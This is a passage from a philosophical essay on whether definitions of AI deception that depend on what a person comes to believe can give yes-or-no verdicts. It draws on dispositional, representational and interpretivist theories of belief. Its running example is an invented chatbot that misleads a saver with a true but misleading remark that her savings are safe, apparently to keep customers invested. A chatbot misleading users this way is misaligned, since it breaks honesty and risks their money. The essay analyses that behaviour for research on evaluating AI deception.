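# Indeterminate human belief and the definition of AI deception

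## Deception defined by what the other person believes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the dictionary definition of "deceive", "To cause to believe what is false", and several definitions of deception in research on artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the same idea. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "cure", so a person has deceived someone only if the other person ends up with a false belief. A lie, however, is still a lie if nobody believes it. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, and Nicole does not believe it, Sophie has lied but has deceived no one. An attempt to deceive can also fail because the statement turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens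 to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where the man was.

These cases suggest a simple schema. An agent deceives a target about a proposition *p* if

1. the agent's conduct causes the target to believe *p*, and
2. *p* is false.

The agent may be a person or an AI system, and the target is the person it deceives or may deceive. "Conduct" covers more than statements, since people can also deceive by packing a suitcase, wearing a borrowed uniform or staying silent at the right moment. A definition is belief-relative if whether conduct counts as deception depends in this way on what the target comes to believe.

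Many people find the schema too broad. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul concludes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Under the schema, she has deceived him. Many authors therefore also require an intention or a benefit. Many philosophers hold that deceiving is always intentional. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) requires a systematic pattern that serves some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), requires a benefit to the system, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) requires both an intent to mislead and an objective.

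Philosophers have amended the first clause too. Some say an agent also deceives by sustaining a false belief that the target would otherwise have given up. Others insist that the agent must cause the false belief through evidence. On this view, someone who implants a belief in vampires by operating on Ben's brain has not deceived him, but someone who writes him a persuasive book about vampires has. A more contested proposal includes cases in which the target merely loses a true belief or never gets one, as when somebody hides the newspaper page that reports an earthquake. All these amendments still define deception by the target's beliefs, but they differ over what the agent must do to those beliefs, and why.

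### A saver and a chatbot

The schema does not require the agent to say anything false. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers use the term "palter" for a true statement made to mislead. If John concludes that Mary has not seen Valentino, the palter has deceived him as thoroughly as a lie would have.

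An invented case has the same structure. Mara has savings in an investment fund and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot truthfully tells her that no customer has ever lost money in the fund. The relevant proposition, *p*, is that her savings are guaranteed. It is false, because nobody has promised to cover losses. Mara rates her confidence in *p* at 35 out of 100 before the exchange, 70 right after it, and 55 a week later. When asked about the fund in conversation, she says "yes, guaranteed", but she keeps her emergency reserve elsewhere.

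This case avoids most of the usual difficulties. Nobody disputes that *p* is false or that the chatbot's remark was true. Suppose the chatbot also meets any further condition on intention or benefit. For example, its developers may have trained it to keep customers in the fund, and it may have learned that this remark does so. Whether the chatbot deceived Mara then depends on whether she believes that her savings are guaranteed and whether the remark caused that belief.

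### What it is to believe something

Philosophers use "belief" to mean taking something to be the case. Belief need not involve reflection, and most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. Philosophers disagree about what this state consists in, and the disagreement bears directly on Mara.

Representationalism is the view that to believe *p* is to have a mental representation of *p* that plays the right role in thought. The representation must be ready for use when the person draws inferences or works out how to get what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this view. On this view, Mara believes her savings are guaranteed if she has a mental representation with that content and draws on it when she thinks about money.

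According to dispositionalism, to believe *p* is to have the pattern of dispositions typical of believing it, whatever inner mechanism produces them. A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, and to feel surprise if she finds none. He allows that a person may have only part of such a pattern, and so be somewhere between believing and not believing.

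According to interpretivism (also called "interpretationism"), a person believes whatever the best overall interpretation of her behaviour attributes to her. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on supplies, an observer makes sense of her behaviour by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Interpretivists hold that having this belief is nothing more than behaving in a way that fits that interpretation.

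A fourth approach replaces yes-or-no belief with credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition written as a number from 0 to 1. On the standard account, a person's credence equals the most she would, or should, pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open and should pay up to 75 cents for such a bet. But whether someone believes a proposition does not depend only on her credence in it. The holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still, many people feel, not believe it, while she does believe, with less confidence, that her son is at school.

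If Mara's reports are accurate, her credence in *p* went from 0.35 to 0.70 and then to 0.55. But the schema contains the word "believe" without a number for how much credence that requires.

### What a yes-or-no definition looks like

A definition is crisp if it gives a yes-or-no verdict on every case by a rule fixed in advance. Cryptography, the study of how to keep information secret or authentic despite attackers, has good examples. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, writes that until 1982 people trusted a cipher because clever attackers had failed to break it. That year Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali stated mathematically what an encryption scheme is supposed to achieve. Rogaway explains that a definition in this field has to specify what the adversary may do and when the adversary has succeeded.

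Cryptographic definitions of security usually take the form of a game. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes one for semantic security, roughly the property that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its content. The game is played by two programs, a challenger and an adversary.

1. The challenger generates a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and a secret key for decrypting. It hands over the public key.
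2. The adversary picks two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit *b*, either 0 or 1, encrypts the message *m_b*, and hands over the result.
4. The adversary outputs its own bit, *b̂*, as a guess at *b*.

The adversary wins if *b̂* = *b*. A judge can determine who won by comparing these two bits in the record of the game, so two judges with the same record cannot disagree. Neither has to ask whether the adversary understood the message, had a hunch about it, or half knew it. Villar's lecture notes in *Codes & Crypto* present a related game as a short program that outputs 1 if the message the adversary names equals the original and 0 otherwise.

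A single win proves little, since blind guessing succeeds half the time. Shoup therefore measures the adversary by its advantage, |Pr[*b̂* = *b*] − 1/2|, and counts the scheme as secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. Rogaway favours letting the scheme's users judge how large an advantage is too large and how much computing an adversary may reasonably do. But this works only because every game has a definite result. If in some games there were no fact about whether *b̂* equalled *b*, the probability of winning would have no definite value for users to judge.

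Deception written as such a game would begin with an evaluator who fixes a false proposition *p* and chooses a target. The AI system talks to the target while the evaluator records every word. Afterwards, the evaluator asks the target whatever questions the rules allow and watches what she does with her money. The last step is to output 1 if the target believes *p* because of the conversation, and 0 otherwise. Someone could carry out every step except the last, which does not specify an operation on the record. In Mara's case, the record contains three numbers, an answer and a fact about where she keeps her reserve, but it does not contain "Mara believes *p*".

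Part of the problem is logical. The schema joins its conditions with "and", so if *p* is true, there is no deception, whatever the target believes. But if *p* is false and the chatbot's remark caused Mara's state of mind, whatever that state is, the schema gives an answer only if "the target believes *p*" has a definite value. If that sentence is neither true nor false, neither is "the chatbot deceived her". The schema is therefore crisp only if the belief condition has a definite value in every case. It also needs a rule for determining that value from the record, and no rule can do this where the value doesn't exist.

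### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

If an evaluator cannot say whether Mara believes *p*, there may be a fact that the evaluator has failed to find out, or there may be no fact about whether she believes it.

The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction with two cases. In the first, people may be unable to tell by looking at a boy whether he is obese, but his mother can work it out from his measurements, so the case is borderline only relative to the method of looking. In the second, somebody cuts one head off a two-headed man, and the question is whether he has decapitated him. Examining the body, interviewing the witnesses and studying every use of the word "decapitate" would not settle the question, because the question itself is incomplete.

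In *True Believers*, Dennett draws a similar contrast for belief. On a realist view, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has caught a particular virus, and observers can often make very good guesses about it. On the view he calls interpretationism, it is more like whether she has style or talent, and a sensible reply begins by saying that it depends on what one is interested in.

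The two positions call for different responses from anyone defining AI deception. If beliefs are like viruses, the schema is sound and the difficulty is one of measurement. Evaluators will make mistakes, as doctors do, and better instruments, perhaps a longer interview or a real bet in place of a rating scale, will reduce them. The chatbot either deceived Mara or did not, even if no one ever finds out which. But if a belief is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the person believes the proposition. Better instruments would then describe her more fully without settling whether she believes it, and an evaluator who writes down "yes" is deciding the answer, though he may think he has discovered it.

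Observers may hesitate and disagree about whether Mara believes that her savings are guaranteed, either because they lack information or because her belief is indeterminate. Some of what puzzles them is missing information that a few questions would supply. Perhaps she keeps her reserve elsewhere only because the fund takes a fortnight to pay out, or perhaps she said "yes, guaranteed" to end a dull conversation. One way to separate ignorance from indeterminacy is to suppose that an observer has kept asking questions until he knows everything that Mara would say, do, think and feel about the fund in any circumstances, and everything that goes on in her head when she thinks about it. Would he then know whether she believes that her savings are guaranteed? If not, because there is nothing further to know, is there still an answer to whether the chatbot deceived her?

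## Belief as a pattern of dispositions, with cases in between

For a dispositionalist, an observer who knew everything that Mara would say, do, think and feel about the fund would know everything about her belief. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, gave the classic description of belief in these terms in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others so without hesitating, agrees with people who say it, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, pictures disasters and warns other skaters. On this view, her belief consists of these tendencies rather than something hidden that produces them.

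Schwitzgebel quotes the passage and develops it into his own account, in which people can be somewhere between believing and not believing. If Mara is in between, then nobody, not even the all-knowing observer, can say whether the chatbot deceived her.

### Stereotypes, excuses and fit

The account starts from stereotypes, clusters of properties people tend to associate with a thing. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, although a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist entirely of dispositions. A hot-tempered person gets angry at small provocations, cools off slowly after a quarrel and soon shows frustration when she doesn't get her way. To have a hot temper is just to fit this description. Schwitzgebel holds that believing works in much the same way.

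The stereotype for a belief contains dispositions of several kinds. Behavioural ones show in speech and action, such as the skater's warnings. Felt ones, which Schwitzgebel calls "phenomenal", are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise if the ice turns out to be a foot thick. Cognitive ones lead to other mental states, as when the skater concludes that the hockey match is off, or starts wanting to go home. The felt dispositions set the account apart from behaviourism, which aimed to translate talk about minds into talk about behaviour. A well-known objection to behaviourism involves "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. Schwitzgebel can count these creatures as believers because they would still think and feel as believers do.

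A missing disposition does not always count against a belief. Joe knows that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and never offers his guests any. He would also keep quiet about it if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel explains that the dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. Joe will agree that there is beer in the fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is able to answer and has not decided to lie. If one of these unstated conditions fails, that excuses his silence, which then does not count against his belief at all. Such lapses tend to be isolated. Once the bomb is gone, Joe talks and acts like anyone else who knows about the beer. But if he tells a thirsty guest that there is none, and no threat, lie or misunderstanding explains it, he will probably depart from the stereotype in many other ways too.

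Some excuses are only partial. Suppose Joe knows that the fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't realise that Budweiser is a beer. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could write a rule that sorts all such cases, and thinks people rely on practised judgement instead.

Someone with every disposition in the stereotype for *p* believes *p*, and someone with none of them does not. For everyone else, the description "believes *p*" fits better the more of the dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inner assent is not enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand.

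How closely a person must fit the pattern, and in which respects, depends on the describer's purpose. Suppose a child revising for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher predicting her score in a quiz on dates may well say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620. A teacher wondering how much she understands about the settlement of America may not say so, even though the child's state of mind is the same in both cases.

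### People in between

Schwitzgebel first argued for in-between states in 2001, using three examples that his critic Rowbottom (2007) retells in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*. In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from a student named Konstantin and knew his surname well. At eighty he will have forgotten Konstantin. In between, he will recall the surname in some situations and not in others, and it seems odd to suppose that the belief vanishes at one instant. Roshini, who teaches fourth grade, never includes 1 when she lists the low primes. But the definition she sometimes gives her class does not exclude 1, and she would happily endorse it unless someone pressed her. Antonio feels sure during a church service, or when a child is born, that there is a God, but at other times he feels just as sure that there isn't.

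Schwitzgebel later added the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies it and deplores how a friend raised a daughter who takes drugs. But she is afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. Saying that her belief changes with the situation leaves open what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son.

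He answers that she is in between, and that even someone who knew everything about her could not classify her as a believer or a non-believer. She is quite confident in one situation and quite confident of the opposite in another, so he does not think she has a middling confidence of, say, 0.6. Her state is different from being unsure how an election will turn out. He accepts that such people cannot be the norm, because talk about beliefs would then have little use.

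### Must there be an answer?

Juliet, a white philosophy professor, teaches ethics and often argues in public that intelligence does not differ by race. Yet a sophisticated question early in the semester surprises her more when it comes from a student who isn't white, and she tries harder to find the good idea in a white student's muddled essay. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, imagines a first-year student from a racial minority asking an older student whether Juliet is one of those professors who think the white students are smarter. What should the older student reply?

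*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes people like Juliet as making a sincere judgement that diverges from their belief. The judgement happens at a particular time, while the belief consists in their general dispositions, which in such cases put them somewhere between believing and not believing.

Tumulty sets aside puzzles that more information would clear up, such as a Juliet who changed her mind last year after reading white supremacist literature. For the cases that remain, she contrasts two approaches. On what she calls the Determinacy View, there is always a definite answer to what Juliet believes, and her mixed behaviour comes from a conflict between definite states. This view has three versions:

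1. Juliet believes that intelligence does not differ by race and also believes that it does. Sometimes one belief guides her and sometimes the other.
2. She has only the egalitarian belief, but a state of some other sort interferes with it. This may be a fear, or what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an "alief", an automatic reaction based on association.
3. She has only the racist belief, and some other state, such as a desire, explains why she talks as she does.

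The alternative is the In-Between View, on which "Juliet believes that intelligence does not differ by race" is neither true nor false. She falls short of a full belief, and she need not be fully in any rival state. The older student may still say that Juliet is a racist, because the first-year wants to know what Juliet's classes are like and the remark does not mislead anyone in that conversation. Tumulty does not think that all beliefs are like this. For example, it is simply true that Michelle Obama believes her husband was born in Hawaii.

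Tumulty's main argument for the In-Between View concerns ordinary forgetting. Frances knows that her friend Harry's birthday is on 13 April and that he cares a great deal about it, but she is overwhelmed with work and lets the day pass. If she doesn't believe that it is his birthday, it is hard to distinguish her from a new colleague who never knew the date. Yet seeing birthday cakes in a bakery window might remind Frances, and it wouldn't remind the colleague. If she does believe it, defenders of the Determinacy View need another state to explain why she did nothing. If she also believed that his birthday was in August, she would be mistaken rather than forgetful, and if she judged Harry unimportant, she would have a motive for doing nothing. Tumulty thinks that people sometimes just forget. Someone can fail to carry the tune of "Tea for Two" without singing another song, and she thinks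 someone can similarly fail to believe something fully without being in another definite state.

She also points out that people often describe one another to influence one another. When a friend says "You really want to quit smoking," it may not be simply true, but hearing it may help make it true. The In-Between View allows for a period in which such a description is neither true nor false. On the Determinacy View, it would have to be false until some exact moment and true from then on.

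### Mara before and after

The all-knowing observer could list Mara's dispositions concerning *p*, the proposition that her savings are guaranteed. The full list would be endless, but part of it might look like this.

| Disposition | Before the chatbot's remark | A week after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a friend who asks that her savings are guaranteed | No | Yes |
| Gives *p* a rating above 50 out of 100 | No (35) | Yes (55) |
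| Stays calm when she hears that markets have fallen | No | Yes |
| Concludes that she need not read the fund's letters | No | Yes |
| Would be astonished to learn that customers can lose money | No | No |
| Would keep her emergency reserve in the fund | No | No |

Suppose that Mara has no excuse for keeping her reserve out of the fund. The fund pays out overnight, and she simply feels uneasy about moving the money. The remark has clearly changed her, since she hardly fitted the stereotype for the belief before and now fits a good part of it. On Schwitzgebel's account, whether to call this a belief depends on why one asks. A friend who wants to know what she will tell other savers can say that she believes it, but a financial adviser who wants to know how she treats money she cannot afford to lose should not. An evaluator of the chatbot might side with either, depending on whether he worries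 more about what she will repeat or what she will risk.

Each of the three versions of the Determinacy View gives a verdict, but the verdicts are not all the same. If Mara has contradictory beliefs, one of them is the false belief that her savings are guaranteed, so the chatbot deceived her. It also deceived her if she believes *p* but keeps her reserve elsewhere because of a nagging fear. But if she really believes that she could lose the money, and says "yes, guaranteed" because she would like it to be so, the chatbot did not deceive her. The evaluator would have to find out which description is true of her, and the dispositions in the table are compatible with all three. On the In-Between View, there is no such fact to find out, so the schema gives no verdict.

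We can force an answer by giving some dispositions priority over others. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017) contrasts an intellectualist approach, on which endorsing a proposition is enough or nearly enough for believing it, with a pragmatic one, on which a believer must also act accordingly. If Mara's "yes, guaranteed" is sincere, she believes what she says on the intellectualist approach, but on the pragmatic approach she does not fully believe it while she keeps her reserve elsewhere. Schwitzgebel prefers the pragmatic approach because he thinks it directs attention to what matters most about belief. But this is a reason to use the word "belief" in a certain way, and people who care about different things might reasonably use it differently.

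### Credences, a prankster and a count

Rowbottom accepts that there might be in-between states, but he doesn't think the examples show that there are. A memory of Konstantin's surname might last for decades and then suddenly become unreachable, and the belief might end then. Even as a student, Schwitzgebel could not have recalled the surname when blind drunk. If occasional failures of recall were enough to make a belief in between, all beliefs would be in between. Roshini simply has inconsistent beliefs, as brilliant people sometimes do. Antonio's case depends on feelings, which are a poor guide to strength of belief. Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted".

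The point about drunkenness is weak against the later version of the account, because being drunk is an excuse, much as a blackout would excuse Joe for not offering a guest a beer. Ramsey's point is good, but Geraldine's case does not depend on feelings alone, since she also says different things and draws different conclusions in different situations.

Rowbottom's own explanation is that in-between believing may be no more than a credence that is highly sensitive to context. If D(*p*, B) is a person's degree of belief in *p* given background information B, she can consistently have D(*p*, B) = 0 and D(*p*, B₁) = 1, where B₁ is different information. Someone who is sure of *p* in one situation and sure of the opposite in another may therefore just have different information in each. If only her mood has changed, her credence is unstable and perhaps irrational, but she still has one at each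 moment.

For Mara, this might mean a credence of 0.9 when a friend asks about the fund and 0.3 when she decides where to keep her reserve. Both credences are definite, but the schema requires that she believe *p* without specifying in which situation. A definition of deception could specify one, such as her next decision about her savings. It would then also need to set a minimum credence that counts as belief.

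Rowbottom next turns to Ryle's example of a skater who is sure that the ice is thin. The skater tells himself so, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders and pictures disasters. But he does not tell other people, agree with them, correct them or warn them, because he would love to see someone fall through. His dispositions are mixed, yet he plainly believes that the ice is thin. Rowbottom grants that Schwitzgebel's discussion of excuses deals with this problem. The skater's wish to see someone fall through explains all the missing dispositions, and he could hardly hope to satisfy it unless he thought the ice was thin. Still, the example shows that an evaluator cannot infer a belief from a list of what someone does without knowing why she does it. Mara's reserve counts against her belief only if she has no good reason to keep it elsewhere.

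His remaining objection is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a precise definition. If belief depends on the proportion of stereotypical dispositions a person has, there must be a total number of them, and nobody can say what it is. A week after the remark, Mara has four of the six dispositions in the table, or 67 per cent, but this figure changes with how we divide the dispositions, even though Mara stays the same. Splitting "tells a friend" into telling her sister, a colleague and a neighbour gives her six of eight, or 75 per cent. Splitting her reserve instead into money for emergencies, the roof and school fees, none of which she would keep in the fund, gives her four of eight, or 50 per cent.

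This need not be a problem for Schwitzgebel, who claims only that the proportion matters "roughly speaking" and leaves the rest to judgement. But a crisp definition would have to list the dispositions that count and give each a weight, and the account of belief provides no way to determine which list is correct.

### Stored representations

Representationalists can answer more directly whether a person believes *p*, with a yes or a no. On their view, a person with mixed dispositions need not have a mixed belief, since she may store a representation of *p* even when it has no effect on what she does. Schwitzgebel's blog post *industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019) attributes a strong form of this view to Jerry Fodor, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. As he reads them, a representation is either present in or absent from a mind or one of its subsystems, except in marginal cases.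 Philosophers often picture this as a "belief box" that either contains a given sentence or does not.

Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that the supposed in-between cases are of several different kinds, and that representations explain them better than dispositions do. They borrow a distinction from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum between failing to store something and failing to access it. On their account, Konstantin's name is still in memory but harder to retrieve, as a well-chosen prompt would show. Antonio has two conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings determine which one guides him.

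Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He complains to his wife and plans a detour, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Moore and Botterill think that Ben's conscious belief and his driving probably depend on separate streams of processing, as do Juliet's opinions and her reactions. Blindsight shows how independent such streams can be. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can steer around objects in their path.

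The distinction between storage and access also weakens Tumulty's argument about forgetting. Frances may have stored the date of Harry's birthday but failed to retrieve it under the strain of work. That would distinguish her from the colleague who never knew the date. It would also explain why she did nothing, without our having to assume that she thinks Harry is unimportant.

The theory seems to give a definite answer in Mara's case. If the chatbot's remark led her to store the sentence "my savings are guaranteed", and the sentence plays the right role in her thinking, then she believes *p* and the chatbot deceived her, regardless of where she keeps her reserve. But this answer depends on what the right role is. Moore and Botterill leave open whether Ben drives to the bridge because of an old belief that it is open or merely out of habit, and they allow that some of the states involved in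 such cases may be only "belief-like". Whatever leads Mara to say "yes, guaranteed" could also be only belief-like. Moore and Botterill also argue that people store beliefs in formats other than sentences, including images, tastes and smells. If Mara has stored a mental picture of a strongbox with the fund's name on it, somebody still has to decide whether that picture represents *p*.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises three further difficulties for theories that treat beliefs as discrete stored representations. The first is saying which of many nearly equivalent representations a person has stored. Mara might have stored "my money is safe there", "nobody loses money in that fund" or "my savings are guaranteed", and only the last is *p*. If she has stored just the first, it is unclear whether she believes *p*. The second is explaining gradual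 change. Mara may come to rely on the thought little by little over several weeks, but on such a theory there must be a moment when she acquires the representation. The third is determining which representation lies behind a given action or inference.

In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism once researchers could identify the structure a person has when she believes her daughter is at school. Until then, he considers it premature to tie belief to any theory of how the mind is built. Representationalists can reply that this is only a lack of knowledge. If such a structure exists, Mara has it or lacks it, even if nobody can look for it yet. The reply is fair, but it makes the verdict on the chatbot depend on a discovery that nobody has made and that may not be useful for defining deception.

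### If understanding is already believing

Some representationalists are psychofunctionalists, who characterise the role of beliefs by psychological laws that researchers have to discover and that need not match common sense (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). *Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) works towards a theory of this kind and concludes that people cannot entertain a proposition without believing it.

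He contrasts this with a theory he calls Cartesian, after René Descartes. It holds that a person first entertains a proposition and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgement, and that accepting and rejecting involve the same mental processes. The Spinozan theory, named after Baruch Spinoza, holds that having the thought *p* is sufficient for believing *p*. On this view, a person accepts a proposition automatically and can reject it only afterwards, with effort and using a different system. Distraction should therefore make it harder to reject a proposition but no harder to accept one.

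Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this prediction. In one experiment they showed people statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "a tica is a fox", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded soon afterwards, and participants had to respond to it as quickly as they could. The interruption made them more likely to later mistake false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones. In another experiment, which Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann describe, participants who had speed-read a false assertion about an imaginary animal called a glark tended to judge the assertion true when they saw it again.

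In a study by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, participants read crime reports containing false statements and then recommended prison sentences. Those who read without distraction recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when the statements excused it, according to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning. They may not have fully discounted what they knew to be false, though a difference of this size might also be due to chance.

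If the Spinozan theory is true, deception as the schema defines it is very common. Nicole would have believed Sophie's lie about her homework until she rejected it, so Sophie would have deceived her after all. The author of a false report would deceive even a fact-checker who reads it to refute it. And the evaluator would have given Mara a false belief about her savings before the chatbot did. In a questionnaire before the conversation, he asked her how confident she was that her savings were guaranteed. She had to understand that proposition to give it a rating of 35, and on the Spinozan theory she believed it as soon as she understood it.

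Later experiments cast doubt on the theory. In the first of two experiments in *Believe It or Not*, interruption impaired people's memory that a statement was false only if its falsity was uninformative. For example, someone who learns that "a tica is a fox" is false still has almost no idea what a tica is, whereas someone who learns that "the shop is open" is false knows that the shop is closed. In the second experiment, participants recognised words that a statement implied faster if they had learned that the statement was true than if they had learned that it was false or did not know whether it was true. This result is hard to explain if people accept every statement as they read it.

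Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. Participants mistook false statements for true more often than true for false when the statements were plausible, and did the reverse when they were implausible. This was a conference poster and deserves less weight than a full paper, but it suggests that people who have lost track of whether a statement was true judge it by how likely it seems.

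The original findings also don't establish the Spinozan conclusion, because the participants made their mistakes when they tried to remember the statements later. Someone who never took in the word "false" may answer "true" because she remembers the statement and nothing against it, whether or not she believed it while she was reading.

Even if the theory is correct, it does not provide the yes-or-no answer that the schema requires. Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree. He thinks that entertaining a proposition raises a person's credence in it to a level that would generally affect her behaviour, and he leaves that level to be determined by experiment. A defender of the schema could exclude momentary acceptance by requiring that the false belief last, but he would have to choose how long it must last and how strong it must be. If he required a rating of at least 60, the chatbot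 would have deceived Mara according to the questionnaire she filled in straight after the conversation, but not according to the one from a week later.

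## Belief as the best interpretation of behaviour

For an interpretivist, Mara believes that her savings are guaranteed if the best interpretation of her behaviour includes that belief. An interpreter can credit her with one set of beliefs and treat whatever doesn't fit as a slip, which can give a yes-or-no answer where her mixed dispositions could not. But two interpretations may be equally good, and if only one of them includes the belief, there is still no yes-or-no answer.

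### How an interpreter assigns beliefs

Dennett calls his version of the method the intentional stance. The interpreter treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. The interpreter then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. People do this all the time. For example, someone who overhears Mrs Gardner telling her husband on the telephone to pick up some wine on his way home with the boss can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine.

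The interpreter starts by assuming that people believe the truths that matter to them and that their experience has let them learn. A false belief has to be explained by a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may falsely believe something because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. Mara's history would be similar. She correctly believes that the chatbot told her no customer had ever lost money, and she assumes that a company would be unlikely to mention this if her savings were at risk.

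An interpretation also has to improve our predictions. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know. For Dennett, the best interpretation is the one that predicts behaviour best. He adds that adopting the intentional stance is optional, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

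The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who doesn't know the speaker's language. The interpreter cannot tell what the speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter starts by noticing which sentences she holds true and in what circumstances. If she keeps making the same sounds when a rabbit is nearby, he guesses that they are about rabbits. He tests this guess against her other remarks, revising his views of her beliefs and of her words in turn until the two fit together. Davidson called this radical interpretation.

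Interpretation works only if the interpreter follows a principle of charity. The interpreter must assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another and that, in simple cases, they are true and are about the things that cause them.

### Why two interpretations can tie

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains ties between interpretations by comparing beliefs to a pattern in a noisy picture. He prints rows of ten black dots followed by ten white ones, then scatters errors among them. The pattern is real, he argues, if describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot. But one picture may have two such descriptions that differ on which dots are errors.

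Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they sometimes make different predictions. Each is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and neither can find anything in his failures that would help him improve. Brown may even predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett allows that one interpretation will often predict better in the end, but denies that this must happen.

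Brown and Jones might reach a similar deadlock over Mara. Brown thinks she believes that her savings are guaranteed, and that keeping her reserve elsewhere is a quirk. Jones thinks she believes that she could lose the money, and that she is speaking loosely when she says "yes, guaranteed". When she inherits a little money, Brown bets that she will put it in the fund, and he is right. When she sells her car, he makes the same bet and is wrong. If their predictions stay equally successful however long they watch, and would have been equally successful in any other circumstances, then on Dennett's view no further fact about Mara makes one of them right.

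Brown and Jones each have a definite answer, unlike in cases of in-between belief, where "she believes *p*" fits Mara only in part. But nothing makes one answer right and the other wrong. An evaluator who used Brown's interpretation would conclude that the chatbot deceived her, and one who used Jones's would conclude that it did not, without either misreading the record. Dennett says that an observer in this position chooses on pragmatic grounds. This is a problem if the observer works for the company that built the chatbot, since the company's interests may influence the choice.

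Davidson also accepted that interpretations can tie, but he thought this no more troubling than being able to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but the pattern among the temperatures is the same. Dennett replies that this analogy understates the disagreement. Zero degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, whereas Brown and Jones expect Ella to do different things. If rival interpretations differed only in scale, an evaluator looking for deception could convert one into the other and reach the same verdict with either, but no conversion turns "she believes it is guaranteed" into "she believes she could lose it".

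When several interpretations of a person's behaviour tie for best, an interpretivist cannot say that one of them is true but nobody can tell which. On Davidson's view, as the philosopher Piers Rawling puts it, there is no more to beliefs than radical interpretation can yield, and radical interpretation does not yield a unique result.

### Insurance that Mara declines

Different interpretations can fit a person's behaviour equally well because what she does depends on both what she believes and what she wants. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes a choice as a known result of two unknowns, the chooser's degrees of belief and the strength of her preferences. If we knew either, we could infer the other from her choices.

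Suppose an insurer offers to cover Mara's savings against loss, and she declines. The premium would cost her 30 units, on the same scale that measures how bad losing the savings would be for her. If she buys insurance only when her expected loss is greater than the premium, at least two readings explain her choice.

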